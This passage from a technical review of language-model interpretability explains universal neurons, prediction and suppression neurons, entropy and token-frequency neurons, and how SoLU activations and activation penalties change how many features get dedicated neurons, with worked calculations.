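$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the others. Both the cutoff and the number of features above any fixed isolation score grow as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of neurons. In a larger model, the top features become still cleaner, and the next ones in the ranking become clean enough to match.

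The exponent for the Pythia seeds, 0.68, corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.5. This agreement is weak evidence because $\beta$ can be set to fit the counts. The model also predicts that the matched neurons should become more selective as networks grow, while the rest should not. Dravid and colleagues observed this pattern. In Pythia, the kurtosis of the matched neurons' inputs rose with network size, while that of the others stayed roughly flat.

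The matched neurons of larger models also fired more on specialised text. Code and mathematics made up a larger share of their strongest activations, relative to their share of the sample. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such shift. We would expect this if larger models have room for features further down the ranking. But importance in this model includes frequency, so none of these results separates the effect of importance from that of frequency.

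### A returning neuron can still be mixed

Gurnee and colleagues chose to study universal neurons because they expected them to be cleaner, and most of those they examined had a clear interpretation. Recurrence does not guarantee this, though. In the model of Dravid and colleagues, two neurons with the same isolation score $s$ for a shared feature, and otherwise unrelated activity, have a correlation of

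$$\frac{s}{1+s},$$

which is the share of each neuron's variance that comes from that feature. A correlation of 0.7 therefore leaves 30% of the variance for other things.

A neuron's rare extra features barely affect its correlation with a neuron in another model. Suppose two neurons in different models both fire on a feature present on 1% of tokens, and each fires equally strongly on its own unrelated feature, present on one token in 10,000. Their correlation is still 0.99. If each had a hundred such extra features, half of its firings would be unrelated to the shared feature, yet the correlation would still be about 0.49. Matching by correlation therefore mostly detects agreement on each neuron's most common feature, so neurons that combine one frequent feature with many rare ones pass the test more easily.

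High kurtosis has a similar weakness. A neuron that fires on ten unrelated things, each present on one token in a thousand, is on for about 1% of tokens. If it is always either fully on or off, its kurtosis is nearly 100, far above the Gaussian value of 3.

A clean neuron can also fail the test. If one model has a single neuron for all capitalised words and another has three equally active neurons for different kinds of capitalised words, each of the three has a correlation of only about 0.58 with the single neuron. Subtracting the baseline could easily bring this below 0.5.

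Dravid and colleagues tested one matched neuron more strictly. They chose a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript and used it to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in six programming languages. It was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, close to the 0.06 expected from random choice. The collection contained only code, so the test couldn't show whether either neuron also responds to something in ordinary prose.

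Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, gave each neuron an automated interpretability score and compared this with its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. More interpretable neurons had better matches in all 12 comparisons among four vision models. The link was weaker among the language models GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. Zhou and Klindt tested these three on the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia, without surrounding text, so the test could reveal little about neurons that respond to topics or to the previous token.

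## Why do many late neurons promote or suppress one clear set of tokens?

Most of the evidence for clean neurons so far concerns what activates them. Neurons late in a language model can also have a clean effect on the prediction of the next token, and researchers can read this effect from the weights without running any text through the model.

### From output weights to token scores

If a neuron has activation $a$ and no later layer reacts to its output, the logits change by approximately

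$$\Delta \approx \frac{a}{s}\,W_U w_{\text{out}},$$

where $s$ is the scale that the final normalisation divides by. The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ has one number per token, which is positive if the neuron raises that token's score and negative if it lowers it. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so raising every token equally changes nothing. Raising one token by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20.

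Gurnee and colleagues sort GPT-2's neurons by how each neuron's effects on token logits are distributed across the vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of tokens and leaves the rest almost unchanged, which gives high kurtosis and positive skew. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a small set, so its kurtosis is also high but its skew is negative. A partition neuron raises the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the other, which gives high variance.

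Take an invented vocabulary of 20 tokens, in which two are years and ten begin with a space:

| Neuron | Effect on token scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +3 on the two years, 0 on the rest | 0.81 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Suppression | −3 on the two years, 0 on the rest | 0.81 | −2.7 | 8.1 |
| Partition | +1 on tokens with a space, −1 on the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No clear role | Bell-shaped, between −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 2.6 |

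The types differ much more in a real vocabulary. If 300 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were years and a neuron raised only those by 3, its kurtosis would be about 166 and its variance only 0.05. The partition neuron would still have a variance of 1.

GPT2-medium has neurons of all three types. One promotes the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years, and another promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues compute the statistics with cosine similarities instead of dot products, so that tokens with long vectors don't dominate.

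### Prediction before suppression

In GPT2-medium, prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the halfway point, and suppression neurons increase sharply at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in all five models they compared, which differ only in their random seed. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, which might have caused the pattern, so they also examined five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results. The three types include almost all the universal neurons in GPT2-medium's later layers.

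In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found the same order in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers. In Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

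These models have ordinary MLP neurons, but in gated models the same output weights can promote a set of tokens when the activation is positive and suppress it when negative. Gerstner and Schütze therefore had to guess the usual sign of each neuron's activation from its input weights when they classified the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B. They counted 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons, mostly in the final layers. These make up less than 1% of all neurons, but the total depends on the cutoffs. They fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance, then set the kurtosis cutoff high enough that no neuron fell into two classes.

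The depth pattern also depends partly on the measure. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding can reveal a clean output only if the neuron writes directly to token scores. An early neuron may write just as cleanly to a direction that a later layer reads, but its list of token effects would still look like noise. The pattern therefore shows where neurons start to act on the vocabulary.

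### Why suppress a token that is about to appear?

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, fire far more often when the next token belongs to that set than when it does not. Their explanation for this surprising result is that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain.

A calculation shows how this can lower the loss. Suppose that in certain contexts the earlier layers give years a total probability of 90%, but a year follows only 70% of the time. Counting only whether the next token is a year, the average loss is

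$$-0.7\ln 0.9-0.3\ln 0.1\approx 0.76.$$

Lowering the scores of all years by 1.35 reduces their probability to 70% and the loss to 0.61. The neuron makes the prediction worse in the 70% of cases where a year follows, but it helps much more in the other 30%. Since years are rare in text overall, a neuron that fires in these contexts fires before years much more often than before other tokens.

GPT2-medium has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for year tokens. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence for the ensemble hypothesis, which they also propose as an explanation for near-duplicate neurons. Under this hypothesis, each neuron would make a partly independent estimate of whether a year comes next.

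Lad and colleagues tested the idea on words ending in "-ing". They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL and trained probes to predict from the neurons' activations whether the next token would be "ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and their probes did about as well as the model. Every probe on a group of neurons did better than any probe on one neuron, and some groups did better than the model. That last comparison favours the probes, since they were trained on a balanced dataset for this one task.

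The result shows that the neurons carry different information, but not that they all estimate the same thing. One neuron might detect "-ing" after "is" and another after "by", and a group that divided the contexts this way would also outperform its individual members.

Suppression can also target particular answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several right answers, which the model has to list one after another. It finds that at every step, models raise the scores of all the answers, then in later layers lower the scores of those already given. MLP layers have no direct access to earlier text, so which answers they suppress probably depends on signals from attention layers.

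Late MLP layers do not always have a clear suppressive effect. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether MLP layers 28 to 35 suppressed the wrong answer in a classification task by copying MLP outputs between 160 pairs of prompts. Where the MLP layers mattered most, they changed the score of the right answer more than that of the wrong one, and no single layer produced the expected suppression. The experiment measured whole layers, so other neurons may have outweighed the effects of any suppression neurons.

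### The " an" neuron

GPT-2 Large has a neuron that mainly promotes one token, " an" (the space is part of the token). To choose between " a" and " an", the model must anticipate the word that comes after it. When a text describes someone picking a pear from a pear tree, then climbing an apple tree and picking something, the model gives " an" a probability of 64%. With a lemon tree in place of the apple tree, it prefers " a".

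The researchers who found the neuron ran the model on the lemon version and replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from the apple version. Replacing the activation of neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference between the scores of " an" and " a". Replacing the activations of all the neurons in that layer recovered 49%, so the net contribution of the others was about zero. The neuron can therefore shift the prediction by itself, but the researchers did not test how well the model does without it.

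The neuron's output weights have a much higher dot product with the vector for " an" than with the vectors for almost all other tokens, with exceptions including variants such as "An". In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model was more likely to predict " an" when the neuron was more active. At the highest activations, " an" was always the top prediction, but the relationship was noisy at lower activations. Several other neurons also promote " an".

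Few neurons are linked to one token in such a simple way. A neuron chosen for its link to " though" looked much less clean at first because it often fired where the model predicted " however". Its output weights promote both words. It is clean if we treat it as a neuron for contrasting adverbs, but a test for " though" alone would count every " however" as an error.

### Why write to only one set of tokens?

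In the middle of a network, a feature can lie along any direction that later layers learn to use. At the output, every token has its own score, and the training data largely determine what that score should be. Models trained from different seeds may represent years along different directions, but they all have to raise and lower the scores of the same year tokens. This may be why late universal neurons have such recognisable outputs.

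Fixed targets do not by themselves explain why one neuron should serve one target, since many neurons could each contribute a little to every token's score. The argument also needs the activation function. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons and has to make two corrections,

$$g_A(x)\,e_A+g_B(x)\,e_B,$$

where $e_A$ raises only the tokens in set A, $e_B$ raises only those in set B, and each amount $g$ is zero until its own evidence passes a threshold. If each neuron handles one set, this is easy.

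If the neurons instead write along $e_A+e_B$ and $e_A-e_B$, raising set B alone requires activations of ½ and −½, and a ReLU neuron can't be negative. Output vectors of $e_A-\tfrac12e_B$ and $e_B-\tfrac12e_A$ avoid negative activations, but the first neuron's activation then has to be

$$\tfrac43\,g_A(x)+\tfrac23\,g_B(x).$$

This is a sum of two amounts with separate thresholds, which one neuron generally can't compute. So if there are only two neurons, each must write to one set of tokens. As with rectification, the argument is weaker when many neurons' errors can average out, or when there are more corrections than neurons.

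Writing to unrelated tokens can also raise the loss directly. Suppose the correct next token is a year to which the model assigns a probability of 10%, and the names of fruits have a total probability of 5%. A neuron that raises the year's score by 3 brings its probability to 69%. If the neuron also raises the score of each fruit name by 3, the year's probability only reaches 52%.

But this harm almost disappears when the unrelated tokens are already implausible. If the fruits start with a total probability of 0.1%, the year reaches 69% whether or not the neuron also raises the fruits. A neuron could therefore promote years in history books and fruits in recipes with little harm, if its gate could recognise both contexts. Suppressing implausible tokens does even less harm, so interference at the output is a poor explanation for why suppression neurons target one clear set of tokens, and the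 need for a separate threshold is a better one.

The depth pattern and the late universal neurons fit the output-role explanation, but they don't rule out importance or frequency as explanations. Years, opening parentheses, digits and pronouns are all fairly common, and getting them wrong is a serious error. If output role alone is enough to explain these neurons, late neurons for rare sets of tokens should be just as clean as those for common sets. Gurnee and colleagues do not report this comparison.

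### One output, many inputs

A neuron may promote one set of tokens in contexts that have little else in common. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, show how this happens in neurons that promote single words. In each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they chose the 40 neurons whose output weights best matched a token's vector. They then found which 20 of 10,000 prompts activated each neuron most strongly.

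Researchers looked for what activated a neuron by taking the dot product of its input weights with the output of each attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text. Different heads activated the same neuron in different contexts. The " number" neuron responded to one head in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and to another in phrases like "passport number". In GPT2-medium, a neuron for "day" responded to separate heads for "one day" and "present-day".

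When Neo and colleagues switched off a head, the probability of the word fell more on prompts where that head had been active, although the changes were small. These examples are among the clearest, but on average, GPT-4's descriptions of the contexts scored only 0.575 at predicting whether a head would be active, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

The " number" neuron is polysemantic if we classify it by the contexts it detects, which include both rankings and passports, but it has a single function if we classify it by what it promotes, since "number" is a good prediction in both contexts. Arora and colleagues describe a similar neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires before forms of "be" in any language. A truly polysemantic neuron would also fire in contexts where the tokens it promotes are *not* good predictions. Neo and colleagues looked only at the strongest activations, so they could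 have missed such contexts.

In OLMo-7B, you usually can't infer much about a neuron's inputs from its output weights. Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's output weights with its two input vectors. For about 60% of the prediction and suppression neurons, the cosine similarity with both vectors was below 0.5 in absolute value. For example, one neuron that promotes "there" fires most strongly after "here or", because its input weights detect signs that a place should come next.

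Another OLMo neuron, in the last layer, affects the score for "again", but its strongest negative activations have no obvious connection with the word. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the residual stream sometimes points away from "again" by accident, because there are more concepts than dimensions, and that the neuron then pushes the score back up. If they are right, the neuron corrects interference, and the unrelated contexts share an error in the score for "again" that a researcher could not see from the text alone.

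### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) propose that high kurtosis over the vocabulary can identify monosemantic directions in newer models too. They started from "concept vectors", neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. Removing one of these neurons makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that neuron's concept. Compared with random neurons from the same layers, the median concept vector was at the 90th percentile for kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B.

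This comparison is partly circular, since these neurons were known for having clear patterns in their token scores. High kurtosis is also common among other neurons. If 1% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B were concept vectors, they would make up only about 5% of the neurons above the 90th percentile for kurtosis, though some of the rest might have other kinds of clear patterns.

High kurtosis shows that a neuron affects few tokens, but not that those tokens are related. If the neuron that raised 300 tokens for years also raised 300 unrelated tokens by the same amount, its kurtosis would fall only from about 166 to 82.

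The pattern is at least learned. In OLMo-2-7B, the kurtosis of the typical neuron's token effects matched that of a Gaussian before training, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. It ended up highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Avrahamy and colleagues found similar patterns across layers in several model families.

They use kurtosis to split mixed neurons into parts, which they call vocabulary channels. Starting from a neuron's weight vector $w$, their method searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

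$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big)+1-\cos(v,w).$$

Here $\mathrm{Kurt}$ is the kurtosis minus 3. The first term favours a vector that affects few tokens, and the rest keeps it close to the original weights. The method then masks the tokens that stand out most and searches again, 50 times in total. It needs no text and works on both input and output weights.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed a channel from a neuron's input weights, the neuron nearly stopped responding to the inputs that best matched that channel but responded to other inputs almost as before. To test output weights, they had the model describe each vector in words. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the model's answers, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made them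 14% to 24% more frequent.

They also asked a language model to choose which of five descriptions best explained why a neuron had fired on a given text. It picked the description of the matching channel 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the descriptions were of sparse autoencoder features instead, it picked the matching one 36% to 49% of the time.

The method runs 50 searches on every neuron, however clean it is, so the number of channels does not measure how many meanings a neuron has. A channel's top tokens may also be ones that the whole neuron barely distinguishes from others. For 20 neurons in Gemma, the median rank of these tokens in the original input weights was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to that of randomly chosen tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues see this as a sign that the channels reveal something new, but it also means that a channel can have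 a clear meaning even when its tokens do not stand out in the neuron's own weights.

One gated neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B promotes different words depending on the sign of its activation. Its activation is positive on code and formal text about negation, where it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". Its activation is negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes "until", "wasn't" and "waiting".

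## Why do some neurons control the model's confidence?

A few neurons in the final layer have very large output weights but hardly change any token's score relative to the others. This is puzzling because a final-layer neuron can affect only the next-token prediction, and weight decay penalizes large weights. In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 945 in layer 23 (L23.945) had the 15th largest weight norm in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. They called it an entropy neuron. Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, so a less confident prediction has higher entropy.

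### How one neuron can shrink every score

The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives a neuron's effect on the logits only if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. But that scale depends on the residual vector $x$:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x-\bar x}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the mean of the coordinates of $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (LayerNorm's learned weights can be folded into $W_U$, and some models also add a fixed bias to the logits.) The scale $s$ is proportional to the length of the vector $x-\bar x$.

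Suppose a neuron adds a vector $n$ that the unembedding ignores, so that $W_U n\approx 0$. This leaves $W_U(x-\bar x)$ as it was but makes the vector longer, so $s$ rises and all the logits shrink by the same factor. If the vector had length 10 and the neuron adds 17.3 at right angles to it, the new length is 20 and the logits halve. With three tokens, the result might be:

| Token | Logit before | Probability | Loss if correct | Logit after | Probability | Loss if correct |
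|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 0.14 | 2 | 66.5% | 0.41 |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 2.14 | 1 | 24.5% | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 4.14 | 0 | 9.0% | 2.41 |

Halving the logits keeps the ranking the same but raises the entropy from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. It increases the loss by 0.26 when A is correct and reduces it by 0.74 when B is correct. If one of these two always comes next, halving the logits lowers the average loss whenever A is correct less than about 74% of the time.

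The geometry also explains the large weights. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 increases the total length by only 0.5%, so a neuron with small weights would have almost no effect on the scale.

A neuron can also lower the scale if $x$ already has a component in the ignored direction. Suppose this component and the rest of the vector each have length 10, so $x$ has length 14.1. Adding 5 to the component raises the length of $x$ to 18.0, and subtracting 5 lowers it to 11.2. GPT2-medium has a pair of neurons with these opposing effects, L22.2882 and L23.945. Their output weights point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.886.

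Gurnee and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons. Raising L23.945's activation greatly increased the normalisation scale and the entropy but mostly left the rank of the correct token unchanged. Raising L22.2882's activation lowered both the scale and the entropy. GPT2-small had an even clearer pair of such neurons.

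In some cases, though, increasing the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. One possible reason is that the ignored component of $x$ sometimes points the other way, so the neuron at first shortens the vector. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that setting activations by hand does not show that the model uses these neurons to express uncertainty.

### What does the unembedding ignore?

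Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that the unembedding ignores. This method splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the unembedding amplifies each. In GPT-2 Small, the amplification drops almost to zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions, which they call an effective null space. The six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively into this space.

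Researchers tested whether the entropy neurons work through the normalisation by replacing each neuron's activation with its average and measuring how much the loss changed on each token. They did this once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed, so the difference between the two results comes from the scale. That difference was large for the entropy neurons but not significant for 100 random neurons.

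The scale accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that architecture and training settings explain the gap. Dropout may be one such setting. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, and the ten or so weakest directions of the unembedding were much weaker in the version trained with dropout.

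Writing to the weakest directions can still affect the model's predictions. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested the weakest 5% of directions in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, with the normalisation scale held fixed. Changes along these directions moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much, because the two leading candidates for the next token often differ along these directions.

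A measure that counts every token equally can miss a neuron's effect on the choice between two leading candidates. Suppose a neuron raises one candidate's logit by 1, lowers the other's by 1 and doesn't change the remaining 50,255. The variance of its logit effects is only 0.00004, but it changes the odds between the two candidates by a factor of 7.4. Some neurons that look like pure confidence controls may therefore also affect which candidate the model predicts. This might account for part of the direct effect in Pythia, though Xu did not test individual neurons.

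### How much do models depend on these neurons?

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's variable scale with a constant, one layer at a time, while continuing to train GPT-2 models. In the resulting version of GPT2-medium, deleting the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, as we would expect if these neurons act through that scale.

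This model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this, because other components also had to handle inputs of varying size.

Yet the model's loss on held-out web text was only 0.025 higher than that of a control model with the same extra training. This suggests that GPT-2 can perform almost as well without entropy neurons, which weakens the case that they are dedicated because they are very important. The comparison is imperfect because the neurons had also become much less influential in the control model.

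Large weights don't reliably indicate importance here either. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found neurons in Llama-3-8B that write mostly to the null space and have little effect on the logits, but their weights are smaller than those of other neurons in the layer.

Chat models go through further training after they learn to predict text, and this often changes how confident they are. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after this training, with similar weights, and concludes that the neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. But the comparison covered only weights, so the same neurons might fire more or less strongly afterward.

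### Neurons that adjust for token frequency

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction towards the overall frequencies of tokens, which are a sensible guess when the context gives few clues. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found what they call token-frequency neurons, which change how far the prediction is from these frequencies.

Such a neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. For example, adding 0.1 times the log-frequencies to the logits doubles the odds of a token relative to one that is a thousandth as common. To isolate this effect, Stolfo and colleagues deleted each neuron while holding the logits' component along the log-frequencies fixed. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, this component accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest examples, so even these neurons have other effects.

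Neuron L23.417 in Pythia-410M brings predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, surprisingly by lowering the scores of common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average favours common tokens even more than their frequencies justify, and that the neuron corrects this.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that the underlying structure is a direction rather than a set of neurons. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with up to 405 billion parameters, a single residual-stream direction, multiplied by the unembedding, gives approximately the logarithms of the token frequencies. The prediction for token $w$ then has the form

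$$p(w)\propto p_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda}\,L(w),$$

where $L(w)$ depends on the context and $\lambda$ measures how far the residual vector extends along the frequency direction. At $\lambda=0$ the overall frequencies have no influence, and a negative $\lambda$ favours rare tokens.

In Llama models, $\lambda$ fell as coherent text accumulated and jumped back up where one article ended and another began. It stayed high when the tokens were shuffled. Any neuron or attention head can change $\lambda$ by writing along this direction, so the model can represent token frequency cleanly without dedicating a neuron to it.

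### Confidence in repeated text

When a passage repeats, a model can copy the next token from the earlier occurrence. Attention heads called induction heads do this by finding what followed the current token last time. Copying makes the model very confident, so repeated text is useful for studying confidence neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. During the second copy, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. They then kept each neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy. For neuron L11.2378, this lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction in entropy was up to 20%.

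As in the example with tokens A, B and C, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss.

Induction heads help activate this neuron. During repeated text, its average activation was about 9. Forcing the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches the head off, lowered the activation to about 4. But replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text lowered the activation only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating, rather than to the particular token the head copies. Later attention heads and MLP layers probably pass this signal on, since the induction head has little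 direct influence on the neuron.

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found the same connection when models answered questions from supplied documents. Deleting five induction heads lowered the activity of entropy neurons in three models, while deleting random heads had almost no effect. The induction heads raised entropy through these neurons but also lowered it by supporting the right answer. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this makes entropy a poor warning sign of false answers in this setting.

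Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons also affect *which* answer a model gives. Their prompts stated a falsehood, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, then repeated the sentence without its last word. In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their average values. When the model had originally given neither the prompt's answer nor the one it learned in training, it switched to the prompt's answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. When it had originally given the learned answer, it switched only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

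These effects are small, but a neuron that only controls confidence should not produce them. The models always chose the most probable token, and dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change which token that is. The switches must come from the neurons' direct effects on the logits or, in models that add a fixed bias to the logits, from a change in the bias's relative weight.

### Neurons that switch off attention heads

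Gurnee and colleagues found another kind of control neuron earlier in the network. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to one. In GPT2-medium, attending to the start-of-text token usually adds very little to the residual stream. For the median head, the vector this token contributes is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that places all its attention there is therefore nearly switched off. If the start token's share rises from 50% to 90%, the contributions of all other tokens shrink to a fifth of what they were.

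Some neurons write vectors that cause a particular attention head to attend to the start token, which makes the head's output smaller. When Gurnee and colleagues removed neuron L4.3594's contribution from the input of a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the start token and its output grew. Like entropy neurons, these attention-deactivation neurons scale down other information without adding much of their own.

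### Do these neurons have one meaning?

Entropy neurons fit the output-role explanation well. Every prediction has some level of confidence, so adjusting it is useful on almost any token. The need for a separate threshold can explain why this function gets its own neuron, as it can for neurons that promote one set of tokens.

The evidence does not show that an entropy neuron responds to a single feature of the input. L11.2378 responds to repetition, but the wrong prediction after "Mes" suggests that it responds to other things too. Its neighbours in GPT-2 Small respond differently. One fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeated passage, when it is still uncertain that copying will work. For two others, cancelling the change in activation during repeated text slightly raised the entropy. Stolfo and colleagues did not determine what activates each neuron across its whole range,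 and the experiments that set activations by hand do not show how the neurons respond to natural inputs.

Perhaps the neuron activates on inputs where the model would otherwise be overconfident. Overconfidence depends on the model's state as much as on the text, so a researcher who read only the top examples could easily miss the pattern. The neuron would also be harder to judge than the " number" neuron that Neo and colleagues studied, because researchers can check whether "number" is a good prediction in each context. Lowering confidence always hurts when the top prediction is right, so single examples cannot show whether the neuron fired appropriately.

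A fairer test would group the inputs that activate the neuron and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy in each group. Suppose that, without the neuron, the model gives its top token a probability of 90% in both repeated passages and recipes. If that token is correct 75% of the time in repeated passages, lowering the model's confidence there helps. If it is correct 97% of the time in recipes, lowering confidence there makes the model more underconfident, so the neuron doesn't only correct overconfidence.

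Gurnee and colleagues compare neurons of this kind to motor neurons, which we describe by the movements they cause rather than by what they detect. If an intended effect on the output counts as a feature, an entropy neuron can be monosemantic even though many different inputs activate it. But the effect has to be described correctly. In the examples of ordinary text that Stolfo and colleagues examined, the token-frequency neuron L23.417 made Pythia-410M less confident. In repeated text, cancelling its extra activation raised the entropy, so the neuron had made the model *more* confident. In both cases it lowers the scores of common tokens relative to rare ones, but labelling it a low-confidence neuron would make it seem to have two opposite functions.

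## Do more features get their own neurons when sharing is made harder or less necessary?

Most of the evidence from language models so far is correlational, and important features also tend to be frequent, so the effects of importance and frequency are hard to separate. Changing the architecture or the training gives a stronger test. If networks share neurons because sharing lets them represent more features, making sharing harder should produce more neurons dedicated to a single feature but also raise the loss, while adding neurons should produce more dedicated neurons without raising the loss.

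### A penalty on activations

One simple way to discourage sharing is to add a penalty of $\lambda\sum_j|h_j|$ on the hidden activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues report that this easily removes superposition from their models but raises the loss. They interpret the penalty as removing features below a certain importance, especially those that don't line up with a neuron.

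We can check this by hand for a rare feature that has a neuron to itself, with weight $w$. When the feature has value $x$, the neuron's activation is $wx$ and the output is $w^2x$. The average cost per occurrence is

$$\frac{I(1-w^2)^2}{3}+\frac{\lambda w}{2},$$

compared with about $I/3$ if the network drops the feature. With the best choice of $w$, keeping the feature is worthwhile if its importance $I$ is above about $1.4\lambda$. If two neurons share the feature equally, their activations add up to 1.41 times as much, so the threshold rises to about $1.9\lambda$.

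The activation probability cancels out because the error and the penalty both arise only when the feature is active. In this simple case, the penalty therefore selects features by how much each occurrence matters, and a feature present on one input in 10,000 has the same threshold as one present on one input in 100.

### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, discouraged sharing in full language models by changing the activation function. GELU is approximately $x$ times a sigmoid of $1.7x$, so each neuron's activation depends only on its own input. They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer, and called the result SoLU:

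$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_j = x_j\,\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

The fractions add up to one, so a neuron with a large input suppresses the others. A feature that lies on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, but a feature spread over several neurons shrinks. The following table compares two inputs of length 4 to a layer of eight neurons:

| Input | Length after GELU | Length after SoLU | Length after SoLU and LayerNorm |
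|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron at 4, the rest at 0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Four neurons at 2, the rest at 0 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. We would expect this loss in performance if the models had relied on features sharing neurons.

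Elhage and colleagues removed this drop in performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. The resulting models, with up to 50 billion parameters, performed as well as ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. They intended the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and help training, but it also undoes part of the penalty on sharing. It gives every vector the same length (before any learned scaling), so a spread-out feature regains its strength, as the last column shows.

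Some competition remains when several neurons are active at once. If two neurons receive inputs of 4 and 2, SoLU turns the ratio of 2 to 1 into about 15 to 1, and rescaling cannot reverse this. A feature spread across many neurons can therefore have a large effect mainly when no dedicated feature is strongly active.

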